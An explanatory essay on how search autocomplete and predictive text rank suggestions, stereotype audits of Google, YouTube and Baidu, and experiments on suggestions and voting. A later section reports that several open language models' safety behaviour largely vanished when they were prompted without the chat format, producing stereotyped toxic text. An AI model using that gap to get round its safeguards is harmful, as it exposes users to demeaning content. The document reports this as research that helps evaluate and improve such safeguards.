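# What search autocomplete and predictive text show about how language models influence what people say, seek and believe

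## How search suggestions and predictive text choose what to show

Search suggestions and predictive text guess what a person is about to type and show the guess before the person has finished. A search suggestion, or autocomplete, is a full query that a search engine offers. Predictive text is the row of words above a phone keyboard, or the phrase that an email editor proposes at the cursor. In *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval*, Cai and de Rijke (2016) traced word completion back about half a century, to tools that saved programmers keystrokes and helped people with physical disabilities type faster. Google launched its version for web search, Google Suggest, in 2004. By 2018 Google estimated that the feature cut typing by about 25 per cent, and it was showing many billions of completions a day.

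Because these features show people words they did not ask for, researchers and courts have examined them for more than a decade. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, make the same kind of guess at much greater length. They assign probabilities to the next word given the words before it, and can generate text from those probabilities. AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, alone has more than one billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search* of May 2026. The audits, lawsuits and experiments on the older features give some grounds for predicting how language models will influence what people say, seek and believe.

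### Counting past searches

A search engine keeps a log of the queries that people submit. The simplest way to complete a new query is to find every logged query that begins with the characters typed so far (the prefix) and to show the ones that people searched for most often. Bar-Yossef and Kraus (2011), in *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion*, named this rule MostPopularCompletion and described it as the standard method. If p is the prefix and f(q) is the number of times the query q appears in the log, the estimated probability that the user is heading for q is:

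P(q | p) = f(q) / Σ f(q′), where the sum runs over all logged queries q′ that begin with p.

Suppose a search log contains three different queries beginning with "am": "amazon" 600 times, "american express" 300 times and "american presidents" 100 times. After the user types "am", their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After "amer", "amazon" no longer matches, so the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The engine ranks the candidates and shows the top few.

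The rule uses past frequency to estimate the probability of the next query, so it works only as far as future searches resemble past ones. It also does badly on short prefixes. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, tested it on a 2006 log from the AOL search engine, using 3.3 million distinct past queries to predict 952 later ones. Each list of suggestions scored 1 if the right query came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. The average score was 0.026 after one character, 0.135 after three, and 0.271 after the first word, which is close to the score for always placing the right query fourth.

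Search engines use several factors besides how often people have typed a query, and Google described its own in October 2020. When interest in a topic rises, a trending query can appear above queries with a higher long-run total. A plain count over several years would react too slowly to a search like "MH17", which surged in July 2014 after the airliner with that flight number crashed. Suggestions also vary with language and place. People who type "driving test" in California and in Ontario see different place names, and the Canadians see the spelling "centre". For long queries that few people have typed before, the system may complete only the last part.

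A user's recent searches also change the list. Someone who has just searched for Richard Nixon and now types "am" is more likely to want American presidents than Amazon. Bar-Yossef and Kraus combined the popularity score with a score for how similar each suggestion is to the user's recent queries. The combination ranked the right query 31.5 per cent better on average than popularity alone.

Google then blocks completions that it classes as hateful, sexually explicit or dangerous, along with those that take a position for or against a politician, make hazardous health claims, or attach disparaging terms to a named person. These filters apply to whole categories of query, which sometimes produces odd results. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Google at first offered no completions about it. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, explained in a letter to Senator Roger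 Marshall that a rule against predictions of hypothetical violence towards current political figures was still in force.

A list of suggestions is therefore a poor guide to what most people search for, and Google warns against reading it that way. Some completions draw on word patterns from across the web as well as on past searches. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (Ha, Kong and Jhaver, 2024) cites evidence that search volume may matter less than people generally assume, and that some suggestions may not be based on earlier queries at all. The counting rule is the core of the method, but outsiders cannot tell how much it affects any particular list.

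### Predicting the next word

To predict the next word, a keyboard uses the preceding words in place of a search prefix and a large body of text in place of the query log. It has to estimate P(word | preceding words), and the older method is again to count. The software counts how often "year" follows "happy new" in the text and divides by the number of times "happy new" occurs. Engineers call a table of such counts for short word sequences an n-gram model.

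A typical phone keyboard shows the three most likely next words and updates them after every tap. As Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, the suggested words are therefore the most predictable ones in their context. An unusual word will seldom be suggested, even if it would suit the writer better.

Counting fails for longer contexts, because most sequences of ten or twenty words have never occurred before. A neural network can estimate probabilities for sequences that were not in its training data, and Google used one for Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail. Smart Compose generates its wording as the user types, whereas an earlier Gmail feature, Smart Reply, offered short answers from a list that people had vetted. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, trained and tested the model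 on about 8 billion English messages. The model's input includes the typed text, the subject line, the email being answered, the date and time, and the user's locale, so it can suggest "Good morning" early in the day and "behaviour" to a British writer.

The system builds several candidate phrases word by word and keeps the most probable. It shows the best one only if its score, the log probability adjusted for length, passes a threshold. In tests on existing emails, 85 per cent of one-word suggestions from the largest model that Chen and colleagues scored this way matched what the writer had written, as did 44 per cent of five-word suggestions. A writer who accepts a suggestion that doesn't match sends a different sentence from the one they would have written, though often one that serves the same purpose.

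To draft a whole message, a language model repeatedly picks a word, adds it to the context, and predicts again. It supplies most of the words, whereas a predictive keyboard supplies only a few. Developers also train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A chatbot's output depends on those choices as well as on how often words appear in the training data, much as search suggestions depend on filters as well as counts.

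### How a suggestion feeds itself

Suggestions are based partly on data from people who saw earlier suggestions. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), a paper on recommendation systems, defines a feedback loop as a mechanism that makes past rankings appear to match users' preferences more closely than they do. A model trained on the skewed data then produces the next ranking, and the cycle repeats.

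Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a day search for a certain name, that 50 of them add the word "fraud" unprompted, and that this is enough for the search engine to start suggesting the name with "fraud" after it. If 10 per cent of the other 950 people take the suggestion, perhaps out of curiosity or alarm, they add 95 searches and bring the day's total for "fraud" to 145. A plain count doesn't distinguish these 95 searches from the 50 unprompted ones, so the next day's ranking is based on almost three times as much apparent interest in the supposed fraud.

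This loop does not keep growing by itself. If 50 people still add "fraud" unprompted and 10 per cent of the rest still accept the suggestion, tomorrow's total is 145 again. But the total can grow if the suggestion moves up the list. *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1.6 million queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that people use lower-ranked suggestions clearly less. If the higher count lifts "fraud" to the top of the list and uptake doubles to 20 per cent, the total becomes 240. The loop can also keep a rumour circulating after people stop searching for it unprompted. If nobody added "fraud" unprompted, 10 per cent of 1,000 people accepting the suggestion would still produce 100 such searches a day, twice the number that put the word on the list.

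Hiemstra calls the process a "destructive feedback loop", because the engine may never get a signal that the suggestion was a mistake. The paper cites one measurement, by the data analyst Seth Stephens-Davidowitz. In the year after Google removed the completion "are Jews evil", people asked about 10 per cent fewer such questions than in the year before. The comparison has no control group, so the drop may have had other causes. If the removal caused all of it, the suggestion had produced about one in ten of the searches, and the rest would have happened anyway.

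A more detailed log can help separate accepted suggestions from searches that people typed themselves. *AmazonQAC* (2024), a data set of searches in Amazon's online shop, records the sequence of characters each shopper typed as well as the final search term. A jump from "iph" to "iphone" suggests that the shopper accepted a suggestion, and an engine could leave such searches out of its count. It would still count searches by people who read a suggestion and then typed it in full. Google's explanations from 2018 and 2020 don't make clear whether the company makes any such correction. Hiemstra proposes taking completions from the clickable text of links on web pages instead of the query log. For two-word prefixes, this method scored 0.415, compared with 0.354 for the log, although people can manipulate links too.

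People who understand the loop can try to start it. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that some companies pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to search for chosen terms and so push an unwelcome suggestion down. One person has a negligible effect on the suggestions for popular searches, but Miller and Record point out in *Responsible epistemic technologies* that a small group can substantially influence the suggestions for a name that few people look up.

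### "Predictions" or "suggestions"

In April 2018 Google wrote that it calls its completions "predictions", not "suggestions", because the feature is meant to help people complete a search they already intended, "not to suggest new types of searches to be performed". Isakowitz repeated this position in 2024, describing autocomplete as a tool that simply predicts queries to save time.

Whether a completion is called a "prediction" or a "suggestion" affects who is responsible for it. An offensive prediction reflects what other people search for, and the provider's duty to its users is to be accurate. If the completion is a suggestion, the provider is also responsible for the effect of showing it to someone. In all the legal cases that Kayser-Bril reviewed, Google argued that its suggestions followed automatically from user behaviour and were outside its control.

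Bar-Yossef and Kraus count a completion as a success if it matches the query the user was about to enter. But once a live system shows a completion, nobody can observe what the user would have typed without it. If someone means to search for a name alone but picks the suggestion that adds "fraud", the system records that choice as a correct prediction.

Google withholds some completions that may well be accurate predictions, partly because users might take them for statements of fact or form an impression of a person from them alone. That precaution makes sense only if the list can influence people, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that autocomplete only predicts what they will type. Google fairly points out that people mostly come with a search in mind and can still type whatever they like. But Miller and Record add that anyone who looks at the screen while typing sees the list involuntarily,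 and may change the query or give up the search because of it. Cai and de Rijke count finding relevant search terms and formulating a better query among the feature's aims, and both go beyond saving keystrokes.

Google has switched between "prediction", which describes how the software calculates the list, and "suggestion", which describes the list's effect on a person who reads it. *The ethical dimensions of Google autocomplete*, a 2023 commentary, observes that these shifts in terminology keep changing the grounds for criticising the feature. In May 2026 Google announced a new search box that "helps you formulate your question with AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete". The 2018 defence does not cover this, because helping someone formulate a question involves more than guessing how it ends.

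### Bias, behaviour and lasting change

Critics and defenders of these systems often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One claim is that the output is biased, for example that a search engine suggests "fraud" after one person's name but not after the name of someone with the same record. Researchers can test this with an audit, in which they send the system many planned inputs and record what it returns. Audits have found many stereotyped suggestions, but they involve no users, so they don't show what people do after reading the suggestions.

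A separate claim is that the output changes what people do. In the worked example, the change is the 95 extra searches. To show such a change, researchers have to compare people who saw a suggestion with similar people who did not, or compare the same people with and without it. Arnold and colleagues compared the same people using a phone keyboard with and without suggestions, and found that they wrote shorter and more predictable picture captions with suggestions on. The suggestions did not have to be slanted against anyone to have this effect.

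The most far-reaching claim is that the change lasts and adds up across a population. The 95 people might open a page or two, find nothing and forget about it, or some of them might distrust the person for years. Only later measurements can show which happens, and they have to include enough people to show whether individual changes add up or cancel out.

Within a few paragraphs, Hiemstra's paper moves from offensive completions and a feedback loop in query counts to the possibility that a dominant search engine could substantially change a country's opinions, so that many people begin to doubt the Holocaust. The paper gives no evidence for that last step because it doesn't measure anyone's beliefs, and the count for a phrase in a query log can triple without any searcher changing their opinion.

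## Audits of stereotypes in Google, YouTube and Baidu suggestions

Since 2013, researchers have often audited search suggestions for stereotypes, meaning suggestions that attach a trait to a whole social group. Researchers can do these audits without access to the search engine's code or query log.

### How an audit works

Auditors start with a template, an unfinished query with a gap for the name of a group. In *Why do white people have thin lips?*, Baker and Potts (2013) combined question words with identity terms to make unfinished queries such as "why do black" and "should jews". They recorded 2,690 questions that Google suggested about 12 social groups, and several later auditors reused their templates.

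The wording of the template affects the result. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, used "Why are [group] so". An adjective naturally follows that phrase, and people probably type it more often to complain than to praise. If most completions are negative, that finding applies to those particular words, and "how do [group]" might produce quite different completions. Even small changes in wording matter. Liu and colleagues entered a formal and a conversational Chinese version of the question into Baidu, China's main search engine. Each version returned nearly 1,180 completions, but only 579 appeared in both sets.

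Suggestions also vary with a user's location and past searches, so auditors try to search as a user with no history would. For their study of race on YouTube, Ha and colleagues wrote a script that opened a new private browser window for every query and never logged in. They ran it three times in July and August 2023, through connections in five US states. The New Jersey results matched those from the other four states at rates between 87 and 97 per cent. Liu and colleagues got the same lists from Baidu using internet addresses in China, Italy and Singapore. Searching without a history makes results comparable, but a real user who has one may never see the list that the auditor records.

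A person or program then has to decide what each suggestion means. *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (posted online in 2026) attributes the difficulty to suggestions being only a few words long, with meanings that often depend on context. For example, YouTube's suggestion "every black man should have a latte" makes little sense without watching the top video, in which a Black comedian jokes that a man holding a latte looks safe to the police. Ha and colleagues looked at about ten videos for each suggestion before coding it. Liu and colleagues had far more text to sort and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to label each completion positive, neutral or negative.

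Even a careful audit can't show how many people type the words, how many of them read the suggestions, or what they think afterwards. Baker and Potts wrote that they made no claim about whether readers absorb the stereotypes, but the *Mail Online* covered their paper under the short title "Is Google making us RACIST?". In *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'* (2013), a post from CASS, a language research centre at Lancaster University, Potts replied that the paper had argued the reverse, that "users may have made Google racist".

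The same post describes a small test by Nic Subtirelu, a doctoral student in linguistics, who searched for "why do black people have big lips" and read the pages that came up. The pages included traces of white-supremacist pseudo-science, but also attempts to answer from evolutionary biology, often with a remark that the question overgeneralises. This is only one person's reading of one query, but it shows that an offensive question can lead to a page that corrects it, so a suggestion's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

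### What auditors have found

Baker and Potts found that questions about Muslims and Jews concerned their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. Baker (2013) wrote in *In the press* that black people, gay people and men had the most negative stereotypes. Since men are on that list, the number of hostile questions about a group does not measure how much discrimination it faces.

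In *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in Google's "autocomplete" function*, Roy and Ayalon (2020) entered 720 search terms about older people into the US version of Google and grouped the suggestions by theme. Suggestions for older men were mostly about romance and sexuality, while those for older women centred on bodily changes and sexual and reproductive health. Roy and Ayalon interpret both patterns as age and gender stereotypes and warn that the suggestions may spread them. Some of the health queries could equally come from older women looking up their own symptoms, since the text of a query doesn't show who typed it or why.

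The YouTube study has the same ambiguity. Ha and colleagues entered 84 query beginnings for each of four groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people) and collected 241 different suggestions, 217 of which fitted their categories. All the suggestions about personal hygiene (six), lack of money (four) and inappropriate behaviour (four) referred to Black people, as did nine of the eleven about aggression, though these numbers are small. Most of the hygiene suggestions were questions like "how often should a black man wash his hair". Ha and colleagues connect them with an old slur about cleanliness, but acknowledge that Black users may simply want advice on caring for textured hair.

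YouTube users upload videos as well as search for them, and some challenge stereotypes. "Can't keep a black man down" is a line from a 2Pac song about police harassment. "Is there a hispanic disney princess" and "can a black man be captain america" express frustration at who gets cast. "Black woman can't buy a dress" seems to mock Black women for being poor, but its top video shows shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one. Anyone who reads that suggestion without clicking sees only the stereotype that the video attacks. YouTube also suggested the slogan "White Lives Matter", a hostile response to Black Lives Matter, but had no equivalent suggestion for the original movement. Ha and colleagues describe this as a removal, though an outsider can't tell whether YouTube deleted the phrase or never generated it.

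Researchers can study suggestions for people's names more statistically, because they can compare many people who differ in known ways. For *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019), Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues collected suggestions for the names of 629 German politicians from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, twice a day for four months before the 2017 federal election. Software turned each suggested word into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped words with similar numbers. The three resulting groups were politics and economics, place names, and personal matters such as "wife", "pregnant" and "tie".

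They then estimated how the share of personal suggestions depends on a politician's sex, age, party and home state. For members of the Christian Democratic Union, the largest party, from the state of Baden-Württemberg, the fitted equation is:

personal share = 0.353 − 0.002 × age − 0.024 if the politician is a man

For a 40-year-old woman this gives 27.3 per cent, and for a man of the same age 24.9 per cent. The gap is statistically significant but small, and age matters about as much, with ten more years lowering the share by 2 points. All the variables together explained about 6 per cent of the variation between politicians. There was no significant pattern in the model for political suggestions.

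*Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (posted online in 2026) also examined German politicians but got a different result from earlier work. It fed each suggestion back into the search engine to collect further suggestions, and repeated this several times. In this larger set, women had significantly more political suggestions than men. Current ministers also had more political and fewer personal suggestions, while former ministers had more personal ones. The study attributes the difference from earlier work to including suggestions beyond the first ten. Since users see the first ten before any others, counting only those may be closer to most people's experience.

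Bonart and colleagues also measured how quickly Google's lists changed. They scored the similarity of two lists from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to the top places. The average score was 0.98 between consecutive collections, but the average score against the first list had fallen to around 0.45 after a year. Some suggestions stayed for most of the period while others came and went with the news, so an audit made on one day will include both kinds, with no way to tell them apart.

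In the widest comparison, from November 2023, Liu and colleagues collected more than 2,000 completions about 146 groups, such as millennials and Mormons, from Google in English and Baidu in Chinese. Both engines often changed the question. Asked to complete "Why are schoolgirls so", for example, an engine might return "Why are teenagers so depressed?". This happened in 53 per cent of Google's completions (389 of 734) and 41 per cent of Baidu's (685 of 1,659). Among the completions that kept the original question, GPT-4 labelled more than half negative in every category on Baidu, and in every category except nationality on Google. Baidu had a higher share of negative completions in most categories, especially religion, politics and lifestyle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are less certain for Chinese, and they took their list of groups from American research.

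### Which groups the filters protect

The providers have responded mainly by removing suggestions. Google said in 2020, in a passage quoted by Liu and colleagues, that automated systems try to block predictions that break its rules, and that its staff then remove those that get through and look for close variants. Baidu publishes no policy on completions.

Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They found that the search engines heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups, and peoples or ethnic communities. Suggestions about age and gender were moderated much less and included negative and derogatory completions. Google and DuckDuckGo removed many suggestions, while Yahoo removed relatively few. In examples from Leidinger's slides on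 the study, Google completed "why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling", while Yahoo completed "why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

Google's filter is also uneven across languages. In *Algorithmic probing*, Rogers (2023) re-ran queries that had previously produced offensive results and found more moderation in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. Google did not moderate stereotypes about older people or about men's and women's jobs.

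Bad publicity accounts for part of this pattern. According to *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024), search engines patched particular completions, such as "are Jews evil", after the press reported them, and then did the same for Muslims and other religious groups. But gender also got plenty of publicity, including a 2013 UN Women campaign built around Google's completions about women, and it was still under-moderated a decade later. Google's written rules don't explain the pattern either, because its published list of protected characteristics includes age.

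Kayser-Bril tested the filters on prominent individuals as well as groups. The experiment repeatedly ran 33 queries in three languages on four search engines, for a total of 1,117 searches, and collected 5,365 suggestions. On average, each search returned almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion, and every two searches returned one false statement. Yahoo produced by far the most. Bing at first looked better than it was, possibly because it responded so slowly that some suggestions never appeared in the browser. Among searches that returned suggestions, Bing offered more slander than Google.

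That result shows how easily an auditor can misread an empty suggestion box. The provider may have blocked the query, but there are other possible reasons. Baidu offered nothing for "boomers", "hipsters" or "blondes", which Liu and colleagues attribute to Chinese users' unfamiliarity with the terms. On YouTube, 77 of the 84 query beginnings about Hispanic people produced no relevant suggestion, perhaps because users type "Latino" or "Mexican" instead.

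Auditors can narrow down why suggestions are missing by comparing search engines. Google returned no completions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups that Liu and colleagues tried, including gay people and lesbians. Baidu returned some for five of them, although it altered the question every time. English is so widely used that lack of interest is unlikely to explain all seven blanks, so a block is the better explanation. Auditors can also compare queries that differ by one word. DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) reports that Google completed "can women" but not "can black women".

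Blanks also distort the scores. If an engine blocks nine of ten hostile completions about a group and shows the tenth, an auditor who counts only what appears will score its suggestions as 100 per cent negative. An engine that blocks all ten gets no score. Liu and colleagues could give no sentiment figure for sexual orientation on either engine, because Google had returned nothing and Baidu had altered every question. Comparing two engines therefore requires the share of blanks as well as the share of negative completions.

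Blocking completions has a drawback for the people it is supposed to protect. For some years Google would not complete the word "bisexual", and DisinfoLab notes complaints from 2014 that this made it harder for people to find information. According to Leidinger and Rogers, Google now adds favourable completions for some sensitive queries, while DuckDuckGo blocks completions for such queries entirely. Adding favourable completions gives users suggestions instead of a blank list, but it makes the list an even less accurate record of what people search for.

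Baker and Potts had suggested that users should be able to flag suggestions and that the engine should hide any that drew enough complaints. Google added a reporting form in 2017. Companies still rely on outsiders to find many of the bad suggestions, and Microsoft told Kayser-Bril that it had acted on the Bing suggestions found in the experiment. Safiya Noble, an American scholar of digital media, complained in an interview with Angwin, a journalist, that reporters and academics do this moral work for the companies unpaid. Relying on outsiders also means that removals depend on what those people choose to investigate, which may be one reason why English has better protection than the Balkan languages.

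### Whether suggestions mirror society

When Google completed "women should" with "stay at home" and "women need to" with "know their place", the UN Women campaign took this as proof that sexist ideas were still widespread. Roy and Ayalon make a similar assumption when they write that suggestions capture a society's beliefs. If they are right, the remedy for an ugly suggestion is to change people's minds.

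In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) finds the campaign troubling because it supports the idea that the search engine is not at fault. Kayser-Bril reports Noble's view that search results and suggestions shape social values as much as they reflect them, and that the company displaying them is responsible for them.

Suggestions partly mirror what people search for, but they are bad evidence of how many people hold a belief. Google draws on real searches, and Baker and Potts thought that offensive questions appeared because many people had typed them. However, an engine that ranks by popularity compares only queries that begin with the same words. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million searches begin with "women should", and 30 of those continue with "stay at home". That completion could rank first because it makes up 30 per cent of the searches beginning with "women should", though only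 three in a million of all searches contained it.

A search also doesn't show what the searcher believes. "White men can't jump" is a stereotype, but it is also the title of a 1992 comedy that people still look up. Several of YouTube's suggestions about Asians, such as "when an asian is bad at maths", lead to sketches by Steven He, a Chinese-Irish comedian who parodies strict Asian fathers. A person may also type an offensive claim to check whether it is true or to argue against it.

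The engines' suggestions also differ from one another. Of the 10,357 different suggestions that Bonart and colleagues collected for the same politicians, only 85 appeared on all three of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. This is partly because they ran DuckDuckGo with English settings and the others in German, and because the engines have different users. Still, anyone who wants to infer German opinion from the suggestions would have to choose which engine to rely on. Clicking a suggestion also adds to its count, as Baker and Potts note in a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*.

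Noble's argument that Google is responsible for its suggestions would hold even if they reflected searches perfectly. A newspaper that prints a rumour can't excuse itself by showing that the rumour is popular, and Google chooses to show these words to people who haven't asked for them. Google's moderation record further weakens the excuse that suggestions only reflect searches. If it can suppress suggestions for every sexual-orientation group in a test, it could also do something about "why are women so". Judges in several defamation suits reasoned similarly from Google's ability to remove pornographic suggestions.

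The company's responsibility for its suggestions doesn't settle which ones it should remove, however, as the complaints about "bisexual" show. Noble's further claim that suggestions shape values needs evidence about the people who read them. Roy and Ayalon propose that people absorb associations from the list without meaning to, which they call incidental learning. This is plausible, but their audit couldn't test it because it had no participants.

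*Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026), by Shagun Jhaver, who co-wrote the YouTube study, summarises research on how users view suggestions. The users studied saw them as the output of a system they couldn't inspect, not as a neutral channel, and drew on their experience of social media to say how a company should moderate them. People who are already wary of suggestions may be harder to influence than the incidental-learning account assumes, unless the learning happens without their noticing.

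### The same method applied to language models

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so researchers can give it the same unfinished questions they give search engines. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) gathered about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 social groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo suggestions, then examined which ones language models had picked up in training. None of the engines returned a stereotype about LGBTQ+ people, possibly because of the filters. A test built from moderated suggestions will therefore miss some of the prejudices that led the companies to moderate them.

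In a 2022 report, DisinfoLab, a research group at William & Mary in Virginia, compared Google's autocomplete with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It gave both systems 265 question beginnings and coded 1,645 completions from each by hand. It classed 43.8 per cent of GPT-3's completions as negative, compared with 30.2 per cent of Google's. The gap was widest in the religion category, where it classed 32.5 per cent of GPT-3's completions as negative and 16.1 per cent of Google's. For Judaism alone, the figures were 47.4 and 10.3 per cent.

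DisinfoLab defined "negative" broadly, counting any completion that promoted a stereotype, implied an intrinsic difference between groups, or tied a group to a topic with no necessary connection to it. Its figures therefore can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who left the judgement to GPT-4. DisinfoLab also excluded prompts that combined two identities, such as "Jewish woman", because Google returned no suggestions for most of them. The exclusion probably understates the effect of Google's filter. GPT-3 at the time displayed a warning about contentious text but blocked nothing, so the study compared a filtered product with an almost unfiltered one.

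By 2024 developers were training chatbots to decline offensive requests, and Leidinger and Rogers tested how well this worked for stereotypes. They gave seven models that anyone can download twelve question beginnings, such as "why are" and "how should", for 171 groups. They kept the first 20 tokens of each reply, roughly fifteen words, and used software to check whether the model had refused, whether the text was toxic (hateful, abusive or demeaning), and how favourable it was to the group. They repeated the test with a safety instruction added, and again without the chat format, the markers that developers put around a user's message so that the model treats it as part of a conversation.

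| Model | Share refused | Toxic replies, chat format | Toxic replies, with safety instruction | Toxic replies, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% | 1 | 2 | 136 |
| Mistral | 62.0% | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% | 1 | 8 | 106 |
| Zephyr | 18.3% | 6 | 7 | 146 |
| Sailor | 8.4% | 12 | 60 | 148 |
| Starling | 7.0% | 0 | 1 | 155 |
| Falcon | 0% | 162 | 222 | 90 |

The first column gives the refusal rate in chat format without the safety instruction. Models that refused more often did not always produce fewer toxic replies. Starling answered nearly every question and produced no toxic replies, while Llama-2 refused most questions and produced one. The safety instruction helped some models and made others worse. It raised Sailor's toxic replies from 12 to 60 and lowered Mistral's refusal rate to 45 per cent.

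The measurements of refusals were rough, even though a refusal in words should be easier to recognise than an empty suggestion box. One method looked for openings such as "I'm sorry", and the other used a trained classifier. They agreed on only 77 per cent of replies, and for Mistral they gave refusal rates of 62 and 37 per cent. Falcon's replies sometimes completed the stereotype and then added an apology. Replies with low toxicity can still contain politer stereotypes, so Leidinger and Rogers also scored the replies' tone.

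Some of the unevenness resembled that of the search engines. "Gay" set off refusals in several models, while "bisexual" and "asexual" mostly did not. The toxic replies followed a different pattern from the search engines, which moderate ethnicity and sexual orientation heavily. Peoples and ethnic groups drew the most toxic replies, with 75, followed by nationalities with 30, gender with 17 and sexual orientation with 14. Adjusted for the number of groups in each category, that is about 1.5 toxic replies per ethnic group and 1.4 per sexual-orientation group, against 0.7 for gender and 0.6 for nationality. Most of the toxic text came from Falcon, so this ranking may reflect that model more than the seven as a whole.

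The last column of the table matters most for search. Without the chat format, six of the seven models went from a dozen toxic replies or fewer to more than a hundred each. Falcon's developers had not trained it with such a format. The models' safety training was for conversation, and much of its effect disappeared when they worked as plain autocomplete. A company that puts a language model behind its search box would have to test it in that role, because good results from the chatbot version may not carry over.

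These results date from March 2024 and cover models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which were small even then. They don't show how often the leading chatbots of 2026 produce stereotypes, or whether the follow-up questions that chatbots offer after an answer contain them. An audit of these chatbots could use the same templates, but the auditor would need to repeat each conversation many times and report how often a stereotype appears, because a model can word its suggestions differently each time and fit them to the conversation so far. The provider would also find it harder to argue that the suggestions only reflect what users type, because a model may compose a suggestion that no earlier user typed.

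## Experiments on whether search suggestions change votes

Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, has run experiments to measure whether search suggestions change how people intend to vote. He ran them after the news channel SourceFed claimed in a June 2016 video that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. In screenshots from that August, Yahoo completed "hillary clinton is" with ten negative phrases, including "a liar", while Google offered only "winning" and "awesome".

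Google denied favouring any candidate and cited its rule against disparaging predictions about named people. Epstein found exceptions, such as "trumpisanidiot" in July 2020. A screenshot can't show whether a filter missed such phrases by accident or by design. Epstein set that question aside and asked how such a difference in suggestions would affect voters.

### Slanted search results

The suggestion experiments build on earlier ones about the order of search results. In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that slanted rankings could change how people intended to vote, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. According to Smithsonian Magazine, more than 2,000 Americans in the study used a fake search engine called Kadoodle to choose between the 2010 candidates for Australian prime minister. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, but for some participants one candidate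 dominated the top results.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. They recruited 3,600 people online, most of them American, and gave them short neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Participants chose a candidate, spent up to 15 minutes reading search results, and then chose again. A third saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, a third saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and the rest saw results that alternated between the two.

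Epstein's measure of the effect, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate:

shift = (p′ − p) / p × 100, where p people choose the candidate before the search and p′ afterwards.

If 50 people out of 100 choose a candidate before searching and 67 do so afterwards, the shift is 34 per cent, because the net gain of 17 people is divided by the original 50. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the share of all participants who changed their minds.

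When people saw no warning, the shift in the British experiment was 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in the original. Of the 800 people who saw slanted results without a warning, 182 switched to the favoured candidate, 29 switched away, and 589 kept their first choice, a net gain of about 19 people in 100.

For other participants, a banner warning that the results favoured one candidate reduced the shift to 22.1 per cent. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured reduced the shift to 13.8 per cent. Only alternating the results removed the effect. Among people who saw no warning, the 8 per cent who remarked on the slant moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did, perhaps because they took the ranking as a recommendation. Warnings have failed, however, in experiments with AI writing assistants.

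### Which suggestions people click

Epstein then ran four experiments on clicks and first reported them in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (2017). The details are in a manuscript attached to *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The finished paper appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, volume 160 (2024).

In the first experiment, 609 people imagined that they had googled Tim Kaine or Mike Pence, the 2016 vice-presidential candidates. They chose one of four suggestions or typed their own search. For each candidate, one list of suggestions included "scandal" and the other had "office" in the same position. "Scandal" drew 41.6 per cent of the clicks and "office" 7.2 per cent, whereas random choice would give each 20 per cent. Epstein attributes the difference to negativity bias, the tendency to notice and click negative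 items more than neutral or positive ones. Undecided voters reportedly clicked "scandal" 14.8 times as often as "office", but that ratio is based on only 57 clicks for "scandal" and 4 for "office".

In a second experiment with 1,126 people, political loyalty also affected which suggestions people chose. Liberals chose "scandal" 49 per cent of the time for Pence, a Republican, and 30 per cent for Kaine, a Democrat. Conservatives chose it 24 per cent of the time for Pence and 51 per cent for Kaine. Negative suggestions thus appeal most to people who already oppose the candidate, whose votes they are least able to change.

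To test negative words more generally, Epstein asked people to look up Donald Trump's grandfather, Frederick. The suggestion "suicide" drew 45 per cent of clicks, far more than milder words such as "fashion". The words were about equally common in English and were rated about equally exciting on a standard scale. But people may have clicked "suicide" partly out of curiosity, because after a man's name it suggests a more surprising story than "fashion" does.

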